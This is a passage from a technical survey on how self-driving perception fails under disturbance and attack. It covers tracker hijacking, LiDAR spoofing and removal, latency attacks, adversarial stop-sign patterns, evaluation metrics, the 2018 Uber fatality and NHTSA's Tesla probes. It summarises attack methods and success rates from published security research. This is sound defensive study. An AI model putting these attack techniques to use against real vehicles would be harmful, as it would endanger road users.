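False alarms limit how sensitive a check for disagreement between sensors can be. At 12 frames a second, a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 frames would mean one every 83 seconds on average. Small calibration and timing errors make sensors disagree on every drive, so a useful check has to tolerate them, and an attacker can try to stay within that tolerance.

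After an alarm, the system still has to identify which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's data with a prediction based on earlier frames and the car's motion, then giving less weight to the sensor that deviates more. If one sensor becomes unusable, the system would switch to a detector that relies mainly on another. A sensor's confidence isn't enough to identify the faulty one, because attacked data can produce wrong results with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues haven't tested any of these proposals, and switching to radar only helps if the radar detector can find pedestrians by itself.

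The car doesn't have to settle the question before it acts. If *p* is the probability that the disputed object is real, braking causes less expected harm when

$$p\,H_{\text{collision}} > (1-p)\,H_{\text{braking}}$$

where *H* is the harm from a collision or from unnecessary braking. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. Averaging the two sensors' scores and ignoring the object if the result is below 0.5 would be a poor policy.

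But a car that brakes hard whenever its sensors conflict lets anyone with a mirror or a laser stop it, perhaps in front of a lorry. A graded response reduces both risks. The car could slow down early, which shortens its braking distance and gives the sensors more time, and stop only if the conflict persists and the disputed object is in its path. It would not slow down or stop for the altered cone, because the sensors all indicate a clear road.

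## What changes when the input is a sequence instead of a single frame?

A detector that misses a lorry in one frame may find it in the next, a tenth or a thirtieth of a second later. Self-driving cars track objects over time, so one wrong frame usually has little effect on the driving. But a tracker can also carry errors forward from earlier frames.

### How a tracker works

Most driving systems use tracking-by-detection, in which a detector processes each frame separately and a tracker links the resulting boxes. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual steps. For each track, the tracker stores a position *x* and a velocity *v*. When a new frame arrives after a time Δ*t*, it predicts where the object should be:

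$$\hat{x} = x + v\,\Delta t$$

It then matches these predictions to the new boxes, usually by how much they overlap. If a box at position *z* matches the track, the tracker corrects its estimates:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + a\,(z - \hat{x}), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v + b\,\frac{z - \hat{x}}{\Delta t}$$

The weights *a* and *b* determine how much the tracker relies on the new box compared with its own prediction. A Kalman filter, the standard method, computes the weights from the expected noise.

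The tracker confirms a new object only after detecting it in *H* frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track only after *R* frames without a match, so a brief miss doesn't end the track. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. The production cars tested by Wang and colleagues keep a detected sign in memory for far longer.

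### Three detections in five frames

A tracker can also tolerate gaps, for example by confirming an object after any three detections in five frames. If the detector reports the object with probability *p* in each frame, independently of the others, the chance of confirmation is

$$P = \sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{5-i}$$

Suppose a rule accepts an object if it is detected in at least three of five frames, and each frame detects it independently with probability *p*. The rule accepts a real pedestrian with *p* = 0.7 with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or 84%, and a false object with *p* = 0.2 with probability 6%. In this example, the rule finds more real objects than a single frame does and accepts fewer false ones, but it adds a delay of at least two frames after the first detection.

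A sticker on a lorry or a bank of fog affects all five frames, so errors in those frames aren't independent. If the detector reports each object either in every frame or in none, the rule leaves the rates at 70% and 20%. The rule can also lower the detection rate. Suppose the 70% is an average of clear stretches, where the detector always finds the pedestrian, and equally long foggy ones, where it finds her in 40% of frames. In fog the rule confirms her only 32% of the time, and the overall rate falls to 66%.

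In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how much a network's output varies between nearly identical frames. They used the same worst-frame test as Taori and colleagues on two collections of general videos, with 3,139 sets of up to 21 similar-looking frames in total. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one collection and 10 on the other. The mAP of three detectors fell by 12.5 to 15.7 points.

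The same results show that errors are far from independent. One network, trained on frames from such videos, was right on 80.8% of the original frames and got every frame in a set right 65.7% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have got all 21 frames right about 1% of the time. Some errors come and go between frames, and a tracker can correct those, but many last for the whole 0.6 seconds or so. Because the frames were selected to look similar, their errors are more alike than errors in frames filmed from a moving car would be.

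### Moving a track sideways

An attacker who only erases an object's box has to do so for *R* consecutive frames, because the tracker keeps tracking the object until then. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate above 98% when *R* is 60. If frames were independent, even a 98.3% success rate per frame would produce 60 successes in a row only 36% of the time.

An easier attack, called tracker hijacking, makes the detector drop the real bounding box and output a similar one slightly to the side, close enough to match the existing track. The tracker then records the shift as movement.

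Suppose a car 1.8 m wide stays directly ahead and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The tracker accepts a detected box if its overlap with the predicted box (intersection over union) is at least 0.3. It then corrects the track's position by *a* = 0.7 times the gap between the boxes, and its velocity by *b* = 0.4 times the gap divided by the time between frames. In one frame, the attack shifts the detected box 0.9 m to the right. The overlap is 0.9/2.7, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts the box. It moves the track 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 m to the right and gives it a sideways velocity of 0.4 × 0.9 × 30 = 10.8 m/s.

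The attack has stopped by the next frame, but the track's predicted position is already 0.99 m to the right of the real car. Their intersection over union is 0.81/2.79, or 0.29, so the match fails. The false track can drift sideways for up to two seconds, and the real car has no confirmed track for 0.2 seconds.

On 20 recorded driving clips, Jia and colleagues' attack had to fool the detector for only two or three frames on average to succeed. Three frames were enough almost every time, whereas simply erasing the object's box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. They counted an attack as successful if the real object's box no longer matched any existing track, so a success doesn't mean a car would crash. Moving a parked car's track into the lane could leave a false obstacle there for two seconds, long enough to trigger braking. Hiding the car ahead for 0.2 seconds is less serious,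 since a following car at 30 m/s travels only 6 m in that time.

The attack is harder to reproduce than these results suggest. When Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried it against Apollo's tracker in *ControlLoc*, it succeeded 24.8% of the time with three detectors and 8.3% with a fourth. They were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well, but they also explain the difference technically. The original attack optimizes the creation and position of the false box at the same time, and the gradients for these two aims interfere. *ControlLoc* handles one aim at a time, and it succeeded in 98.1% of digital tests across four detectors and four trackers, taking 2.8 frames on average.

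Ma and colleagues then printed patches 74 cm square, fixed them to the back of a car and filmed it. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the correct track in 31 of 40 videos, and in none of the videos without a patch. The attack worked 85% of the time in bright sun and 70% inside a parking structure. The attacker needs to know the detector but not the tracker, because most trackers of this type work similarly.

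Some newer trackers use a network that carries learned features of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) attacked such trackers with simulated blur and noise. One of them, MOTR, lost 36 points on the score for linking detections to the right object, while more robust trackers lost 8 or 9. The attack did more damage in crowded scenes, where people often block each other from view and the tracker depends more on its memory.

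A temporal consistency check can catch crude hijacking by flagging impossible motion. The box in the example jumps 0.9 m sideways in a thirtieth of a second, which is 27 m/s. If a check rejected anything above 2 m/s, the attacker could move the box by only 7 cm per frame and would need 15 successful frames to shift it by 1 m. But boxes jitter even without an attack, and 10 cm of jitter between frames looks like 3 m/s. The check therefore has to average over several frames, which delays the alarm. Nagata and colleagues' defence, which compares LiDAR with inertial sensors, is also a consistency check, but it protects the car's estimate of its own position rather than its tracks of other objects.

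### The pedestrian whose history disappeared

A tracker can lose essential information without an attack. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. But it kept changing her classification, and after each change it no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path.

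| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
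| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without them, the system relied on what objects in the class it had assigned her typically do, such as follow the lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It could have used her velocity to predict that she would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian.

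The car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Within the system's braking limits, it could have stopped in about 42 m, so a correct prediction 2.1 seconds before the impact would have been early enough. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid her within those limits.

Other failures contributed to the death. The operator was looking down and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The system was designed to delay braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because Uber feared false alarms. It also didn't brake hard when doing so would only make a collision less severe. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

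A test that scored each frame separately would have recorded some wrong labels for a person the system had detected, but it wouldn't have shown that the system discarded the evidence of where she was going each time the label changed.

### Detectors that use several scans

A multi-frame detector uses earlier LiDAR scans to help find objects in the current one. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested whether this makes detectors more robust to spoofing. They simulated attacks on 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo dataset, which has ten scans a second. The attack switches on and off in blocks of 32 scans. Scan *i* is under attack if *sᵢ* = 1, where

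$$s_i = \mathbf{1}\big[\lfloor i/32 \rfloor \bmod 2 = 1\big]$$

Each drive therefore starts with 3.2 seconds of clean data, followed by 3.2 seconds of attack. A span of 3.2 seconds is long enough to fill the memory of every detector tested, since the longest memory covers 32 scans.

For injection, the team inserted the points of real cars from other recordings into the scene, using 500 to 1,000 points in the hardest setting. The false car either kept pace with the real one or stayed still like a parked car. For removal, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. The removal rates and the chance that the attack fires at each distance came from Sato and colleagues' physical tests.

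The table shows six of the nine detectors. The false car stays in one place and has 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Scans used | mAP without attack | False car detected | Real car hidden, 20° sector | Real car hidden, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
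| CenterPoint | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors that score higher without an attack resist removal attacks better but are more vulnerable to injection attacks. The number of scans seems to matter more than that score. DSVT scores almost as high as MSF and PTT without an attack, but it uses only one scan, and under attack it behaves much like the other single-scan detectors. Giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one made real cars harder to hide in the 60° test but raised the detection rate for false cars from 32% to 45%.

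The narrower sector is more damaging because the simulated attack removes every point within 20°, but only 90% of points within 60°. With no points left on the car, even a memory of 32 scans hardly helped. In the injection test, MSF detected more than half of the false cars, but its mAP fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, so the standard score barely reflects this weakness.

Memory helps most at the beginning of an attack. With a 40° sector, the single-scan CenterPoint missed the target 95% of the time. The four-scan version missed it about 47% of the time in the first attacked scan, but about 90% once all four scans were attacked. When the current scan was clean again but the other three were still corrupted, its miss rate fell to about 15%. PTT's miss rate fell just as abruptly, from about 85% to 10%, with 31 corrupted scans still in its memory. These detectors give the current scan much more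 weight than earlier ones, so they recover quickly but are poorly protected against newly corrupted scans.

A tracker would reduce the danger from removal more than from injection. At ten scans a second, a tracker with a two-second limit deletes a track after 20 misses in a row. If each scan independently had a 77% chance of hiding the car, the chance that all 20 scans in a given run would hide it is only 0.5%. A false car needs to be confirmed only once, by three detections in five scans. If each scan independently had a 32% chance of detecting it, five scans would include at least three detections 19% of the time. A 32-scan attack contains six separate groups of five, so the chance of at least one confirmation is 1 − 0.81⁶, or 72%. Hiding and appearing attacks on road signs differ in the same way.

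A fake parked car fooled all nine detectors more often than a fake car that kept pace with the real car. Single-scan detectors showed the same difference, so the parked car's consistency over time can't be the whole explanation. A fake parked car would also pass a check for impossible motion.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible for the weakness to injection. Developers often give a detector more examples by copying cars from one scan and pasting them into another, which is almost what the attack does. To separate this from the effect of memory, the team added a module to the PHiM detector that tracks which parts of the scene should contain something. The module lowered the removal attack's success from 86.8% to 82.3% in the 60° test, but it made injection more successful in five of six settings, by 2.4 points on average across all six. This is consistent with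 their suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the experiment changed the detector's memory and not the use of pasted cars in training.

The removal results are more realistic than the injection results. In earlier physical tests by Sato and colleagues, an attacker could draw an arbitrary shape only on the old VLP-16, so the injected cars in *ATLAS* may not be possible on many newer sensors. The scoring is strict, because a box has to overlap the false car by at least 70%. A box 1 m out of place along a 4.5 m car overlaps it by 64% and doesn't count, although a driving system would probably still brake for it. Zhang and colleagues list tests with real spoofing equipment as future work.

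### When the answer comes too late

A car driving at 30 m/s moves 3 m between scans at 10 Hz. If the detector takes 80 milliseconds, the car has moved 2.4 m since the scan when the output arrives, and 5.4 m just before the next output replaces it. If the system drops a scan, the second distance grows to 8.4 m.

Ordinary benchmarks don't measure the effect of computation delay, because researchers compare each output with the frame it came from, however long the computation took. In a streaming evaluation, they compare the latest available output with where the objects are at that moment. An uncorrected error of 5.4 m would fail all four distance thresholds in nuScenes. The system can correct the position of a stationary lorry using the car's own motion. For a moving vehicle, it also needs the tracker's estimate of that vehicle's velocity. Hijacking the tracker falsifies this estimate, and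 Uber's software kept discarding it.

Even ordinary road scenes can slow a detector down. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) found that LiDAR detection is the bottleneck in Apollo and Autoware, and that it takes longer when it reports more objects. A system running at 10 Hz drops any frame that takes over 100 milliseconds. Changing fewer than 670 points in a scan increased the average delay by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9%. This also made the predicted paths of other road users less accurate. The problem rarely shows up in recorded data, since Apollo detected more than 50 objects in less than 0.3% of nearly 300,000 nuScenes scans.

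An attacker can slow down the tracker too. Flooding the detector with false boxes has limited effect, because most systems cap the number of boxes per frame. *SlowTrack* (2023) gets around the cap by making false boxes appear in one part of the image after another. Each group of boxes starts new tracks, and the attack makes the group reappear just before the tracker would delete those tracks. As tracks accumulate, matching them takes longer. A large *R*, which preserves the tracks of real objects when the detector briefly misses them, also preserves the false tracks.

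In simulated drives with Apollo, the attack caused a crash 95% of the time on average, compared with 20% and 41% for two earlier attacks that slowed only the detector. The attackers knew the detector and altered the camera images directly, so these results don't show that a printed pattern could do the same.

### Outside driving

Shankar and colleagues found flickering errors in videos that were not road recordings, so these errors are a general weakness of image networks. Training on noisy or blurred images didn't help much. Networks trained this way still lost a median of 15.6 and 16.6 points on the worst frames of the two collections.

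A drone that follows one person needs a tracker for a single object. Ma and colleagues describe AttrackZone, an attack that misleads such trackers with a projector. It requires knowledge of the tracker's network, though it also worked on related networks. Waiting for confirmation from later frames wouldn't filter out the written signs that Burbano and colleagues used against drones, because a sign stays in view for many frames.

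An event camera records brightness changes at each pixel as they happen instead of taking frames, so a confirmation rule has to specify a length of time rather than a number of frames. Such a rule would remove brief noise, but a false pattern that lasted longer than the chosen time would still pass.

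## Do perception errors become driving errors?

A perception error endangers someone only if it changes how the car moves. In the road study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, two of the disturbances thinned out the LiDAR point cloud in different ways. At its strongest setting, one made the perception software lose 35% of the objects it had previously detected in a recording, yet a real car completed its route under the same disturbance. The other made the software lose only 6% of the objects, but the real car's run ended in a collision.

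These percentages don't show which objects went undetected or for how long. A car can miss every vehicle parked behind it without consequence, but failing to detect one parked car beside its path for half a second in a bend may be enough to cause a crash. The consequences of a false detection also depend on where it is and how long it lasts. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows a simulated drive in which the car stopped because one corner of a non-existent object lay in its lane.

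### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

One remedy is to score a detector by how much its errors would change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on the drives in nuScenes. From a map and the boxes of the last two seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each 30 cm square at a series of moments over the next four seconds. They run it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and measure how far the two forecasts differ:

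$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta}\sum_{x} p_\Delta(x)\,\ln\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)}$$

Here *p* is the forecast from the true boxes, *q* is the forecast from the detector's boxes, *x* is a square and Δ is a future moment. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner considers only one future moment, when the car can either drive on or stop. With the true boxes, the planner assigns a 90% probability to driving on. If the detector reports a nonexistent car directly ahead, that probability falls to 10%, and the score is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. A nonexistent car in a car park beside the road lowers the probability only to 88%, and the score is 0.002. Average precision would count each error as one false box.

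On nuScenes, a leading detector did worst when a false object made the lorry ahead seem to move backwards, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. It did best while the car was waiting at a traffic light, although it reported several pedestrians who weren't there. Philion and colleagues also asked people which of two sets of errors was more dangerous, using 75 scenes where PKL and the standard nuScenes score disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. Some respondents' comments suggested that they hadn't fully understood the task, and agreement with laypeople's intuition is weaker evidence than a link with actual crashes would be.

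Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found it only somewhat correlated with mAP, which doesn't show that PKL ranks detectors better. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the score may change drastically with the choice of planner, and that its size is hard to interpret. A planner trained on perfect boxes may also react differently from one that engineers have tuned to tolerate a particular detector's mistakes. PKL also doesn't account for how other road users would react to the car during the forecast, or how an error at one moment would affect what the car's sensors record at the next.

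### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, simulated the rest of the driving system. They printed the patterns from three stop-sign attacks, which later failed on most production cars, at full size and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They ran four detectors on the videos to measure the detection rate at each distance. In the simulator, they deleted detections at random to match these rates and passed the rest to a tracker, a planner and a controller. They tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each.

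The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against YOLO v2 across nine distance ranges, but none of the five pairings made the car run a stop sign. The detection rates for YOLO v2 help explain why.

| Distance to sign | Ordinary sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
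| 20–45 m | 0% | at most 0.1% |

Beyond 20 m, YOLO v2 couldn't detect the ordinary sign either, but the average counts those misses as successful attacks. By the same calculation, the detector missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. The attack worked best within 5 m, where a car at these speeds can no longer stop in time. At the distances where the car had to decide whether to stop, the detector usually found the sign often enough for the tracker to keep tracking it.

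Wang and colleagues then adapted the attacks to a moving car. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all apparent sizes of the sign equally, but a camera doesn't record all sizes equally often. A sign's width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/*s*². If a sign is 50 pixels wide at 40 m, a car travelling at 25 mph and recording 20 frames a second captures 36 frames while the sign grows to 100 pixels, but only 12 while it grows from 100 to 150. The team weighted each size by how often the camera would record it, and left out distances at which braking would come too late or the detector couldn't find the sign anyway.

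The adapted attacks made the car run the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average. Their average success against the detectors rose only from 55% to 73%, but at the distances that mattered for braking it rose from 31% to 69%. An attack's average success rate is therefore a poor measure of its danger unless the tester also reports the distances at which the attack works.

With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², one of the original attacks made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector led to collisions with a simulated pedestrian in 47% of runs, even before the team adapted it. The simulation probably understates the danger because it treats misses in different frames as independent, whereas real misses often last long enough for a tracker to drop the object.

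### How an error spreads

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined this process across 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph from the manipulated sensor, through the errors in each module, to a physical result such as a collision. Each link in the graph holds only under a certain condition. For example, a false LiDAR object becomes a false object for the whole system only if LiDAR outweighs the camera in sensor fusion, and it causes hard braking only if the system places it close to the car.

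Studies often don't show whether a perception error would survive sensor fusion. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only four on a system with fusion. The design of later modules can also stop an error. Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting their movement and may skip the prediction for an object that isn't moving fast enough. An attack that makes a parked car seem to creep forward may therefore fool a prediction network tested on its own but have no effect in Apollo.

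Tracking and prediction can also amplify an error. Spoofing a LiDAR object within 5 m of a car is hard because a real object there would return a dense set of points. An attacker could instead place a fake moving car further away. If the tracker accepts it and the prediction module forecasts that it will cut in, the planner may brake hard.

Zhang and colleagues tested three such chains on nuScenes recordings. In the first, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track and discarded the old one with its history, so the system had no forecast for the car. Uber's software had lost a pedestrian's history in a similar way. In the second, a one-second delay in the LiDAR data made a fused detector miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. In the third, an error of less than 1 m in the car's own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards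 it.

These demonstrations used selected recordings, and no vehicle responded to them. The graphs are expert judgements without probabilities, so they can show that a path is possible but not how often an error would follow it. Two researchers drew each graph independently and then agreed on one version. Fifteen specialists checked graphs for papers they had written or knew well. They mostly approved, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The review also leaves out end-to-end driving models.

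### Seventy-two disturbances on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues measured what happens between a disturbed input and the road. They applied 41 camera disturbances at five levels and 31 LiDAR disturbances at three, including weather, noise, blur, missing data and artificial patterns. The tests had three stages:

- **Recordings:** the team disturbed a 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds, and compared each system's output with its output on the original data.
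- **Vehicle hardware:** they replayed recordings on the car's computers and excluded disturbances that took more than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per point cloud.
- **Road:** they added the remaining disturbances to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself at 20 km/h, starting with the strongest level and reducing it after each failure.

The team removed five camera and eleven LiDAR disturbances from the hardware test. Three published snow simulations took between 0.9 and 36 seconds per point cloud, so the team replaced them with a simpler model that took less than 4 milliseconds. This model deletes a point at distance *d* with probability 1 − *e*^(−α*d*), where α sets the severity, and adds false points near the car.

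On the road, 15 of the 36 remaining camera disturbances and 16 of the 20 LiDAR disturbances caused a failure at one or more levels. Six of the LiDAR disturbances caused failures at every level. Camera failures included wild steering at the start, turning too much or too little, and collisions, while LiDAR failures were mostly collisions.

Errors on the recordings predicted these results poorly. For the camera network, the error was the mean squared difference between its steering commands with and without the disturbance. A filter that keeps only fine image detail produced an error of 0.10, among the lowest, but at the strongest level the car collided after completing 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops produced an average error of 0.80 across the five levels, yet the car finished the route even at the strongest level.

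A low average error can include a brief but dangerous steering command. If a network turns the wheel one radian (57 degrees) too far in one frame out of 100 and makes no other error, its mean squared error is only 0.01. The danger also depends on when the error occurs. Many of the camera failures clustered in the middle of the route, where the car had to turn and then pass parked vehicles, so the same wrong command might have been harmless on a straight stretch.

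The main LiDAR score on recordings was the share of originally detected objects that the software still found. Under impulse noise, which adds scattered outliers, this share averaged 96% and the bounding boxes moved by at most 7 cm, yet the car failed at all three noise levels. Even within 5 m of the car, the system kept at least 94% of its detections in the runs that succeeded. But the team saw vehicles disappear and reappear between scans, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

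To compare the stages, the team used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Error on recordings | Correlation with failure on the road | 95% interval | Shared among the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: steering error | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.64 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR: lost detections | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 2 of 5 |
| LiDAR: error in box position | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.43 | not reported |

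The recordings therefore contain some information about road failures, especially for the camera system. The lack of overlap between the five worst camera cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The team made 119 road runs, about one for each combination of disturbance and level, so a combination's failure rate was either 0% or 100%. Dozens of combinations tied for worst, so the list of five depends on how the team broke the ties. The LiDAR correlation may also be lower because the hardware test removed two of the three disturbances that had reduced detections the most.

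### Training on disturbed images

The same team then trained the camera network further on the original images and one copy of each, altered by a random disturbance at a random level. They compared it with the original network in real adverse conditions, driving the full route three times with each network in each condition.

| Condition | Further-trained network: completed runs | Original network: completed runs |
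|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Low sun | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A difference of 12 to 1 in the bad conditions is too large to be chance, and the researchers alternated the two networks so that changes in the weather would affect both. The benefit didn't depend on realistic simulation. The original network had finished a slightly shorter route under the strongest simulated raindrops but failed every time with real ones, so the simulated raindrops were a poor test, though they may have been useful for training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the disturbances from that of the additional training. The further-trained network also drove slightly more accurately in normal conditions.

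All the driving was on one 450 m street with parked cars, three bends and no lane markings, and the camera network was trained on that same street. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² needs only 3 m to stop. The camera system was a small steering network, and the LiDAR system found objects by geometric clustering rather than with a deep detector. The study shows that scores on recordings can be misleading, but its correlations may therefore not apply to large driving models or to detectors such as CenterPoint.

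### Planning scores that ignore the cameras

An end-to-end model outputs a planned path, so researchers can score the plan directly instead of the detected boxes. The usual score on nuScenes is the L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's positions over the next three seconds. Researchers also count how often the planned path would hit another road user.

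In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), a small network that received the car's past path and speed, but no camera or LiDAR input, had an average L2 error about 20% lower than that of models with such input. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path, because a human had driven it, and kept only the car's speed, acceleration, rate of turn and a navigation command. Their network, Ego-MLP, still matched the leading models without camera or LiDAR input. They also disturbed the input of VAD, one of those models. The table gives the nuScenes detection score alongside the planning scores.

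| Planner and input | Detection score | L2 error | Path hits a road user | Path crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, ordinary input | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, simulated rain | 29.1 | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% |
| VAD, blank images | 0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, reported speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | – | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
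| Straight on at current speed | – | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Losing all its cameras increased VAD's L2 error by only 9 cm, so VAD is robust by this measure. The likely reason is that the human driver went straight on in 73.9% of nuScenes, and a model given the car's speed can usually predict where such a driver will be in three seconds. A robustness test based on L2 error would therefore favor a model that ignores its cameras, since disturbing the images can't affect a plan that doesn't depend on them.

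The L2 error also penalises safe plans that differ from the human's. If the human waited behind a parked van and the model correctly drove around it, the model's plan counts as wrong. Adding more scores helps only partly. UniAD, another leading model, has an optional step that moves its path away from other road users. This step lowered the rate of collisions with them from 0.62% to 0.51%, but raised the rate of crossing the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

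*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop testing is still useful because it is fast, and that the problem lies in the choice of test scenes and scores. *NAVSIM* (2024) changed both. It removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, as well as scenes in which even the human driver scored badly. The score of a driver who holds speed and direction fell from 79% to 22%, while the human score rose from 91% to 95%.

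NAVSIM gives a model real sensor data once, then simulates its plan for four seconds while everyone else moves as recorded. The score is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

where *NC* is 1 without an at-fault collision, *DAC* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, and the other terms measure progress, time to collision and comfort. A smooth, safe plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92. If it leaves the road, it scores 0, however close it is to the human's path.

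This score agreed better with closed-loop results than the distance-based scores did. However, that comparison used planners that received perfect information about their surroundings, so it doesn't show that NAVSIM predicts the consequences of perception errors. *BLUE* (2026), which presents a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and language into driving actions), also notes that NAVSIM doesn't capture errors that build up over time, because the model never has to respond to the view its own plan leads to.

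Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), its success rate is the share of drives that reach the destination in time without a traffic violation, while its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, rebuilds scenes from real camera images and lets other vehicles react to the car. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM to test models trained only on NAVSIM data. It also uses a newer version of NAVSIM that adds scores for lane keeping and obedience to traffic lights.

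These scores measure driving skill, not robustness. Measuring robustness requires running the same model with and without a disturbance and comparing its driving, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their small network. They note that few researchers have done this on real roads. In 2025, Burbano's group showed that an attacker can use roadside text to change the decisions of driving agents based on vision-language models, but their attacks don't show how fog, mud or a failed camera would affect such an agent.

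## What do crashes, recalls and fleet mileage show?

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested one car on one 450 m street. Commercial fleets drive millions of miles in ordinary traffic, where they meet situations that no test designer planned. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes. But nobody repeats the same drive with one condition, such as fog, removed, so investigators have to infer the cause of a crash, often from data that the manufacturer holds.

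### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024).

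By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes two failures. FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The software meant to detect poor camera visibility also failed, so the driver got no warning or got one only immediately before the crash. Corruption benchmarks such as nuScenes-C measure the perception error but not the failure to detect poor visibility. A detector that loses 40% of its score in dense fog is less dangerous if the car detects the fog and slows down or warns the driver in time.

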